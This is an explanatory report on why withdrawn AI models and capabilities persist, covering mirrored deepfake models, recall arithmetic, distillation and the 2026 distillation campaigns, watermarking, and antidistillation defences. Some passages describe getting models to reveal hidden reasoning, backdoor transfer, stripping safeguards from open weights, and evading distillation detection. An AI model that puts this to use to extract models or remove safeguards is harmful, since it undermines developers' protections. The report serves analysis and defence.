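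The archivists gave the re-uploaded models bland names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. But the files were exact copies, so their fingerprints matched those of the originals. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, of the University of Zurich, had a list of the deleted models and their fingerprints, which the reporter used to find the re-uploads. Hugging Face could presumably have done the same, but according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

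Roughly 5,000 of the 50,000 deleted models had turned up on Hugging Face when the story appeared, which left about nine in ten missing. The ban probably made most of the deleted models much harder to get. However, the archivists were still at work, and nobody can count the copies on private disks. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) concludes that models released this way "cannot be fully recalled" even if a platform later adopts stricter rules.

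In a later, larger study, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026, *Monet*) searched eight sites for image models that their makers openly advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content and copyrighted characters. They found 23,947, counting each site's copy separately, and 40.76% of these were mirrors of a model on another site. Most of the mirrors, 8,318 of 9,760, were on a single archive that publishes no content policy and mainly links to files stored elsewhere.

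Of the harmful models on that archive, 997 (11.99%) had already disappeared from Civitai, where they came from, but anyone could still get them. The percentage isn't a survival rate for banned models, because the study didn't count the models that Civitai banned and nobody archived.

People reacted quickly when Civitai changed its content rules on 23 April 2025. Of the harmful models on the archive that Wang and colleagues dated to that month, nearly four fifths arrived the next day. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

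### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose that N people hold a copy and that each of them, independently, deletes it with probability p when asked. The chance that no copy survives is p multiplied by itself N times:

P(no copy survives) = p^N

If each holder independently has a 99% chance of complying, a recall from 100 holders has a 37% chance of removing every copy. With 1,000 holders, the chance falls to about 0.004%.

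| Chance that each holder deletes | 100 holders | 1,000 holders | 10,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The chance that a recall succeeds completely depends almost entirely on the expected number of people who refuse, which is N(1 − p), where N is the number of people who hold the file and p is the probability that each of them deletes it. The chance is about 37% if one refusal is expected and about 0.005% if ten are. A recall is therefore likely to succeed completely only if the expected number of refusals is well below one, however many people hold the file.

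A takedown cannot be relied on to remove every copy of a popular model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 6 million downloads in a month, though many were no doubt repeats or automated. Suppose, generously, that only one in a thousand came from a separate person who kept the file. That leaves 6,000 holders. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of refusing to delete it, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 45%.

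The formula assumes that holders decide independently, but often they don't. Sometimes that makes a recall easier. If a thousand people keep their only copy with the same cloud company, that company can delete them all at once, so the chance of success is the chance that the company agrees. GitHub removed 403 repositories in this way after one letter.

The archive of harmful image models has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 424 accounts on Hugging Face, so that platform could quickly remove all of those files. Two of the collections held the same 9,982 files, which gives the archivists some protection against losing an account, but both collections were on the same site.

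In other ways the formula is too optimistic. It uses the same deletion probability for every holder, but some people collect models so that nobody can take them away. For a given average, unequal probabilities always make it less likely that every copy will be deleted, and a single holder who will never delete reduces that chance to zero. The takedown itself also increases N, as it did when Civitai announced its ban and people rushed to download.

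A recall can also be undone. Someone who kept a copy can upload it again a year later, and it starts spreading again. To prevent this, the developer would need to find that copy first, but it has no list of who got the file from a friend. However strong the legal demand to delete the file, a holder who claims to have done so usually can't prove it.

These calculations are about copy rollback, and by that standard a recall that leaves twenty copies in obscure places has failed completely. Such a recall may still have kept the model from most of the people who would otherwise have used it.

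### What takedowns do achieve

Takedowns work best on people who don't want a model very much. Somebody who used to type a name into Civitai's search box now has to learn that an archive exists, find it and work out which blandly titled file is the right one. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* treated the ban as a serious setback for people making sexual images of others without consent, and for casual users that seems right. Judged by how much harder it made the task, the ban undid some of the gain for casual users but none of it for people who had already saved the file.

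The takedown may have had little effect even on a determined newcomer, because small models of this kind are cheap to remake. Wang and colleagues found one group that sold custom image models from a price list, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters, and displayed 914 completed commissions. A customer whose favourite model had been removed could pay for a new one.

A takedown can also keep a model out of lawful business. A company that offered the leaked LLaMA to paying customers would have broken Meta's non-commercial licence and given Meta an obvious target. This matters because most people never run a model themselves and rely on a host. But it only works if the host cares where its models come from. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 of the harmful models they studied to offerings from two companies that run image models for customers online, and 1,517 of the matches traced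 back to the archive. Such hosts let people use a model without having to find the file.

People who keep using a withdrawn model also lose support. Nobody fixes its bugs or adapts it to new software, and programs that download it from the old address stop working until someone updates them. Of the Hugging Face collections behind the archive, 80% had no description or an empty one, so the page would give newcomers little help. For a popular model, however, volunteers soon provide the missing support, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

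None of this makes the surviving copies safer. People can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, and Hugging Face already offers thousands of models altered this way, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

Takedowns probably work better against very large models. About 95% of the image models that Wang and colleagues found were adapters, small files that work with a base model on a good home computer. Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per weight. Few hobbyists would store a file that large just to have it, and fewer could afford the chips to run it. A withdrawn frontier model may therefore circulate less freely than small image models have.

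Most people who wanted to run such a model would have to rent machines in a commercial data centre. The data centre's operator can receive a takedown request, but could act on it only if it knew which customers were running the model. A foreign government or a large company with its own data centre would not need to rent. Hardware costs therefore keep out small users but may hardly affect the actors that worry governments most. These costs also fall over time as chips get cheaper and people make smaller models derived from the original.

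A copy can also become more capable after its release, because its holder can apply training methods invented later. In early 2025, researchers led by Niklas Muennighoff further trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that Alibaba had released the previous September, on only 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. The resulting model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on competition mathematics.

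This makes recall harder to time. Two years after a model's release, somebody may discover a cheap way to give it a dangerous skill. By then, people have had time to copy, compress and merge the model, and anyone with an old copy needs only the new method, which its inventors may well have published.

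## Distillation: how outputs carry a capability into other models

Distillation lets anyone who can use one model (the teacher) pass some of its abilities to another (the student) without having the teacher's weights. The student runs on that user's own machines, so the teacher's developer can't switch it off. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. In 2026 American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission on a very large scale.

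### How distillation works

An engineer gathers prompts that cover the skill the student model should learn, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, and has the teacher model answer them. The engineer throws out answers that are plainly wrong and trains the student to produce the rest when it gets the same prompts. The student is usually already a capable model, often one whose weights anyone can download.

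The details of the training depend on how much of the teacher the engineer can see. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. If the text so far is "The bug is in the", the teacher might give "parser" a probability of 60%, "lexer" 30% and "loader" 10%. Someone who has the teacher's weights can read all three numbers, while an ordinary customer sees only the chosen word.

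With the full probabilities, the engineer adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

L_full = − Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v) · log p_S(v)

Here t runs over the positions in the answer and v over the vocabulary. The terms p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token v, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

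With text alone, the loss is

L_text = − Σₜ log p_S(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token that the teacher actually wrote at position t. If the teacher wrote "parser", training pushes the student towards "parser" and gives no hint that "lexer" was a reasonable second choice. That only becomes apparent when another sampled answer contains "lexer". Averaged over enough samples, the second loss equals the first, so the text does eventually carry the same information. But if the teacher gives some continuation a probability of one in a thousand, it turns up about once in a thousand samples, and a student trained on text may never meet it.

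Outsiders can usually use only the second loss. Some hosted services also return the probabilities of a few likely tokens. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, 2026) counts these among the outputs that may reveal a developer's intellectual property. If the teacher is an open-weight model, anyone can calculate its full probabilities, but matching them token by token is straightforward only when both models have the same vocabulary.

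Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how valuable access to a teacher's probabilities can be. A student with 8 billion weights, already trained on its teachers' answers, solved 55% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school pupils. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of chip time. Training the student instead to match a teacher's probabilities on answers the student wrote itself raised the score from 55% to 74.4% and took only 1,800 hours. An outsider who has only the teacher's text cannot use this method.

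A teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If four attempts score 2, 4, 4 and 10, the average is 5, so training makes the fourth more likely and the other three less likely. A simple program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but for an essay or a design decision, the engineer can send each attempt to the teacher with a list of criteria and use the score it returns.

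In this arrangement, the student learns from a grader's judgments and never sees a model answer. It may eventually outperform the grader, because judging work is often easier than doing it. The grader's replies can be as short as a single number, so the person collecting them reveals little about what the student is learning.

### What students pick up from a teacher

Early imitation models seemed much better than they were. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. On tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, they had closed little or none of the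 gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily.

The same study found that imitating ChatGPT worked much better on a narrow task than across a broad range. Training the 13-billion-weight model on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations lowered its score on a factual question test from 20% to 15%. Training it instead on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those on the test raised its score to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%.

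Distillation results improved greatly once teacher models wrote out their reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) trained six smaller open-weight models on the same set of about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step solutions by its reasoning model R1. It did no reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

| Student's weights | Starting model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science questions |
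|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.3 | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| 671 billion (R1, the teacher) | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The starting model made a large difference. After the same training, the smallest student solved fewer than a third of the contest problems, while the 32-billion-parameter student solved nearly three quarters. Size was not the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter student, which began as a model specialised in mathematics, solved more of the problems than the slightly larger Llama student.

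DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using reinforcement learning without a teacher. After more than 10,000 training steps, it solved 47% of the contest problems, while the distilled version solved 72.6%. For a model of that size, training on a teacher's examples worked far better than a long run of reinforcement learning.

Distillation can work with very few examples if they are well chosen. Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 examples, with reasoning taken from one of Google's Gemini models, to make an older Qwen model better than o1-preview at competition mathematics. From 59,029 questions, they selected 1,000 that were well written, difficult and varied. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Without extra techniques at answering time, the trained model solved 15 of the 30 contest problems, up from 8 before training. It solved 11 when trained on 1,000 questions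 chosen at random, and 16 when trained on all 59,029.

A model trained on a thousand worked solutions probably already had the mathematics from its original training and learned to work at length and check itself. But distillation can also enable a model to solve new problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With enough attempts, the original models matched or beat versions trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training had mainly made existing abilities more reliable. However, a model distilled from R1 solved problems that the model it was built from could not solve even with many attempts.

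*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a teacher model helps in training a student from scratch. The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, using the teachers' full output probabilities. They could predict a student's final loss from the student's size, the amount of text it trained on and the teacher's loss. A better teacher helped only up to a point, after which a small student could get worse. With enough data and computing, ordinary training matched distillation.

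Busbridge and colleagues concluded that distillation saves computing power if the teacher already exists or will train many students. If someone has to build a teacher to train just one student, training the student directly is generally a better use of computing power. An outsider who distils a competitor's hosted model can benefit from these savings because someone else has already paid for the teacher.

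*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a teacher model with a preference for owls could pass it to a student trained only on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. The preference did not transfer when the teacher and student had different underlying models, as they would if Alibaba distilled Claude. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that number sequences could also pass on behaviour connected with benchmark performance.

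The 2026 study also gave its teachers a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model refuse a request. The teachers refused almost every time they met the trigger, but students trained on their text inherited little of this. Students trained on full probabilities could inherit substantially more. (Because a rare behaviour can drop out on the way, developers can also use distillation to make the removal of a skill last.)

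This bears on safety, though a planted trigger differs from an ordinary refusal to help with a weapon. If a distiller asks only about programming, the saved answers contain few or no refusals for a student model to learn from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it unlikely that illicitly distilled models will retain the teacher's safeguards.

An outsider can easily copy a teacher model's way of working through problems, or a narrow skill that plenty of examples can cover. Broad factual knowledge is harder to copy, and rare behaviours may not transfer at all. A small company can't turn a weak model into a frontier model by buying answers, but a large developer that already has a nearly competitive model can gain much more from the same answers.

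### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

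According to Anthropic, the three companies wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader, and also gave it finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. Moonshot was interested in coding, using software tools and interpreting images. MiniMax concentrated on coding agents. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

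Anthropic made a bigger accusation in June, this time against Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, the Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* was reporting more than 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

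Anthropic's figures show how spreading requests across many accounts makes such campaigns hard to spot. The 28.8 million exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day, or 26 a day per account, and plenty of honest programmers send more than that. At the later campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, about 850 each. That is much more conspicuous, although an automated coding agent can make hundreds of requests in an ordinary day's work. To find the quieter campaign, a developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending the same kind of request.

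In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of a distillation campaign that involved far fewer requests. OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users, partly to make distillation harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated its models into reproducing this reasoning where they could read it. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company first saw the activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 when OpenAI stopped the operation on 28 July.

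The 4,000 users had sent an average of four prompts each, or about 16,000 in total. That is far fewer than in the Alibaba campaign, but Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples of good reasoning. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much a distiller gained.

OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, published no technical evidence. Anthropic described its methods in more detail. It matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with its product plans. But these figures come from one side, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that takes the threat very seriously, labels them as allegations that nobody outside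 has verified.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), supported the companies with a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, as well as the three companies that Anthropic accused in February. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) had objected in May that American laboratories were treating a "widely accepted industry technique" as theft and a security threat.

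DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained text from other AI systems.

### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek got from other companies' models. Anthropic attributes the Chinese companies' rapid advances "in significant part" to American models. It has a commercial interest in this claim and also a policy interest, because it uses the claim to argue for restrictions on chip exports,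 which it has long supported.

SCSP concludes that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering. Its chart of a combined index of more than 50 benchmarks puts the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, about 3 points behind in January 2025, when R1 came out, and about 9 points behind by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 onwards, so most of the narrowing came before them, and the gap then widened while they were under way. This counts somewhat against the idea that distillation explains the convergence, but the gap might have widened further without distillation.

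The quantities also make the word "core" hard to accept without more evidence. The agencies write of "billions of tokens", while DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, was trained on 14.8 trillion. Even 100 billion tokens from American models would have been less than 1% of that. DeepSeek and Moonshot still had to build very large models of their own, and the experiments with models distilled from R1 show that the results depend heavily on the model being trained.

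However, a small amount of data can have a large effect late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or to work as an agent. The nearly 26-point difference between DeepSeek's two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model came from late training alone. Distillation from American models could plausibly have saved the Chinese companies months of work on particular skills, especially coding. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues for sanctions against the companies but acknowledges that the benefit of any one campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside".

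The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, well after the original R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and anyone could download Kimi K3 from 27 July. If the agencies are right, some of Fable 5's capabilities reached an open-weight model within about seven weeks of Fable 5's release, even though a government order made it unavailable for nearly three of those weeks. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), confirms that one distillation case involved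 a Fable or Mythos-class model, though its overview doesn't name the company responsible.

### After the accounts are closed

A developer that discovers a distillation campaign can close the accounts, which stops the collection until the operators open new ones. In the campaigns Anthropic described, this took them a matter of hours, according to Just Security. Shutting down the teacher model ends collection completely. Neither step affects the answers the operators have already saved or the student models they have already trained.

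At the average rate of the spring campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, operators would have collected about 1.9 million answers in the three days between Fable 5's release and its suspension. That is more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train all six of R1's student models. MiniMax switched within a day, which suggests that some operators already had the accounts and prompts ready.

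A distiller can also train only on the outputs that the host allows. Fable 5's classifiers would have kept many answers about attacking software out of the saved data, but not answers about ordinary programming. A model that gets better at understanding and repairing code may well get better at finding flaws in it.

The saved answers are easier to hide and share than a model. A thousand worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each take roughly 40 megabytes as plain text, which fits in a couple of emails, while Kimi K3 takes more than a terabyte. The answers also become more useful as open-weight models improve. In 2028, somebody could use answers saved in 2026 to train a much better student model than any available when the teacher model generated them.

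Once a student model is public, others can use it as a teacher. DeepSeek published R1's weights and the six students under a licence that expressly allows people to distil them. Anyone who does so never queries the models DeepSeek may have learned from, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not see it happening.

Even a complete copy rollback of the teacher would therefore leave its students working. Any task that a student had learned to do as well as the teacher would then cost whatever the student costs to run, which may be less than the teacher did.

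### Recognising a student's origin

A platform that looks for derivatives of a withdrawn model by comparing weights will not find students distilled from it. A student's weights come from its own starting model, so the comparison would correctly trace one of R1's smaller students to Qwen but would not show that R1 taught it. To identify the teacher, investigators have to examine the student's outputs.

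The crudest clue that a model was trained on another model's outputs is that it introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because the web is full of chatbot conversations that any developer may have collected by accident. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared phrases did not reliably identify the teacher model. Sequences of parts of speech, such as a habit of following an adjective with two nouns, were better for picking the right teacher from a short list. If the true teacher isn't on the list, this method will give a wrong answer.

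A developer can prepare better evidence in advance by watermarking its model's text. At each step, its software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then slightly raises the probability of the favoured ones. Readers don't notice the change, but a student model trained on the text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens. The holder of the key can test for this preference by counting those tokens in the student's output.

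In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues measured how well this works. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the watermark even when only 5% of the training text carried it. A clean model would produce such a strong result less than once in 100,000 tests. This method would suit Kimi K3, whose weights are public. It is weaker on a student that outsiders can use only through a hosted service. A distiller can also remove part of the watermark by having another model reword the answers before training.

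Identifying the teacher model doesn't by itself remove the capability from the student, but it can supply evidence of distillation. A watermark in the finished student would show that somebody trained it on Claude's answers, whereas Anthropic's account records show only that somebody collected them.

### Making answers less useful for training

Since a developer can't recall its model's answers, it has good reason to make them less useful for training other models. Hiding the model's reasoning is the simplest defence and takes almost no computing, though honest users lose a way to check how the model reached its answer. But DeepSeek allegedly got around this defence by asking Claude to reconstruct plausible reasoning, and in July operators got OpenAI's models to reveal their actual reasoning.

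The alternative is to alter the text. Early methods run a small stand-in student alongside the teacher and choose tokens that would make the stand-in learn badly, which takes extra computing and slows down every answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead has a model write good reasoning first and then rewrite it so that it makes poor training material. Two capable open-weight students, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got worse when they trained on the rewritten text. The separate rewriting step appears to be essential, because when the researchers asked the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning directly, students' accuracy stayed within 3% of what clean text gave them. The defender therefore has to generate each piece of reasoning twice.

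Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, avoid most of this drawback. They add a fixed adjustment to the teacher's internal calculations, which changes the style of its answers while mostly keeping them correct. Student models from several families learned less from the altered answers, and the method needed very little extra computing. A distiller who checks the answers can find them correct and not realise that they are poor training data.

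Ngo and Chattopadhyay apply the adjustment only to requests that look malicious, so its usefulness depends on how accurately those requests are detected. Suppose 1% of requests come from distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest requests. About 52% of the altered answers would then go to honest customers. The three US agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas customers whose accounts are closed can at least complain.

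Distillers also adapt to defences. According to the agencies, Chinese companies run quality checks to catch such countermeasures, and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Libon therefore proposes judging a defence by the attacker it has to withstand, particularly how many requests the attacker can send and how many different prompts they have. *DistillGuard* (2026), a test-bed for comparing defences, starts with a competent open-weight student because a real attacker would. A defence that looks strong against a weak student with a fixed set of answers may do little against a company that can buy ten times as many answers.

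Altering text also does little to stop people from using the teacher as a grader. A score out of ten has no style to alter, and giving wrong scores would mislead the many honest customers who use models to mark work.

Cost does little to deter the largest companies from distillation. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens for the output of Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, the 28.8 million answers in the spring campaign would have cost about $720,000 if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. The prompts would have cost extra, and for coding agents they can cost more than the output. A defence that forced a distiller to collect twice as many answers would add another $720,000. That would deter a university laboratory or a small criminal group, but it would be a minor expense for Alibaba.

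## Published methods: how a capability is rebuilt without the original

A developer can rebuild what a rival's model does without having the model's weights or any of its answers. It needs to know roughly how the rival did it, and to have chips, data and skilled staff. Access rollback and copy rollback leave all of these in place, so they undo a capability gain only until another developer finishes the same work.

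### What rivals can learn

A technical paper usually describes a model's structure, the stages of its training and the results. Some papers also describe failed attempts, which saves readers from repeating them. Most papers leave out the exact training data and many small settings.

Leaked code reveals many of those settings. Someone with a developer's training software can see how it filters data, how fast it adjusts the weights at each stage and how it keeps thousands of chips working together. But they still lack the data and the chips, and engineers rarely write down why they chose one setting over another. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, and had founded an AI company in China. Nobody has shown that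 the company built a competitive model.

Knowing that an idea works helps a rival, even without the details. Most research ideas fail, so managers hesitate to spend heavily on any one of them. Once a competitor has shown that an idea works, managers know to fund it and to try again if their first attempt fails.

Developers disagree about how much of this they can safely reveal. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), hoping they would help developers agree on when to slow down. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that laboratories had long treated these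 curves as among their most sensitive secrets. Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. A competitor can learn from it that a much lower loss is possible, but not how to achieve it.

Anthropic was more guarded with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public therefore has METR's conclusions about risk but can check few of the reasons for them.

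### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. It published two charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more computing for this training and with more time on each problem. It also published the full reasoning for a few sample problems, in which the model caught its own mistakes and tried other approaches.

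OpenAI withheld the training algorithm, how it scored the model's attempts, the data and the model's size. Customers saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Competitors therefore knew which capability to reproduce but had to guess how OpenAI had built it. Many guessed that OpenAI scored each step of the model's reasoning separately, or that the model searched through a tree of possible next steps, much as a chess program does. DeepSeek tried both and reported in its R1 paper that neither had worked well at scale.

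A simpler method worked for DeepSeek. It gave its existing model, V3, problems whose answers software could check, and rewarded the model for a correct final answer in the right format. DeepSeek gave this first version, R1-Zero, no worked solutions. During training, the model began to reason at greater length, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek had published the underlying algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

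DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after o1's announcement, and released R1 with its weights and a detailed paper on 20 January 2025. On the same day, Moonshot AI published a report on Kimi k1.5, which it had trained in much the same way. Neither model's training used tree search or separate scores for each step. OpenAI had disclosed almost none of the details of its method, but two competitors reached a similar one within about four months.

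Some of that speed may have come from distillation, although DeepSeek denies having copied OpenAI's reasoning. But the method also works without distillation. Within days of the R1 paper, a group at Berkeley led by Jiayi Pan used it to teach a model with 3 billion weights to solve arithmetic puzzles, for less than $30 of computing. The model learned only one narrow skill and was far from rivaling o1, but a graduate student could now test an idea that OpenAI had treated as a trade secret four months earlier.

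The R1 paper also helped better-funded groups. DeepSeek later reported that the computing for R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, not counting the millions it had spent on V3. Since V3's weights were already public, another company could start from them and pay only for the reasoning training.

### How fast rebuilding gets cheaper

The cost of matching an old model falls because chips improve and because researchers find training methods that need less computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) isolates the effect of better methods by tracking how much computing it took to train a model that performed as well as AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, that amount had fallen by a factor of 44. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient, and the two gains multiply.

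Rebuilding GPT-2, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2019, has become much cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000. In July 2024 he reproduced the model for $672. By early 2026, training a model of similar quality with his open-source project nanochat took three hours and cost about $73.

| What people rebuilt | Period | Fall in cost | Average fall per year |
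|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-level image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44 times less computing | 1.7 times |
| 93% accuracy on the ImageNet picture test | 2017–2021 | from over $1,000 to $5 | about 3.8 times |
| GPT-3 | 2020–2022 | from at least $4.6 million to about a tenth | about 3.2 times |
| GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | from about $43,000 to $73 | 2.5 times |

The ImageNet and GPT-3 figures come from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The GPT-3 figure is based on a claim by Mosaic, a company that sold training services.

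None of these models is anywhere near today's frontier. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a rate for more capable ones. They first had to compare models that had taken different tests, so they fitted one scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests:

score = σ(α(M − D))

Here M is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%.

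They then related capability to F, the number of calculations used in training:

M = k · ln F + b

In this equation, k is the benefit of extra computing and b is the quality of the training methods. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models at several sizes using the same methods, so b was the same within a generation and the differences between sizes gave a k of about 0.168. Among the leading models of all developers, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

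The estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, while the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large models, but they had too little data to test this.

Anthropic's recent disclosures are consistent with a high rate of algorithmic progress. Kaplan wrote that such progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, 10^26 calculations would cost about $140 million, which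 many companies and most governments could raise.

### How long an actor has to wait

Cheaper training helps both rich and poor developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. If costs fall sixfold in a year, a university with $1 million can train a model that previously cost $6 million, while a company with $100 million can train a model with new capabilities that would have cost $600 million.

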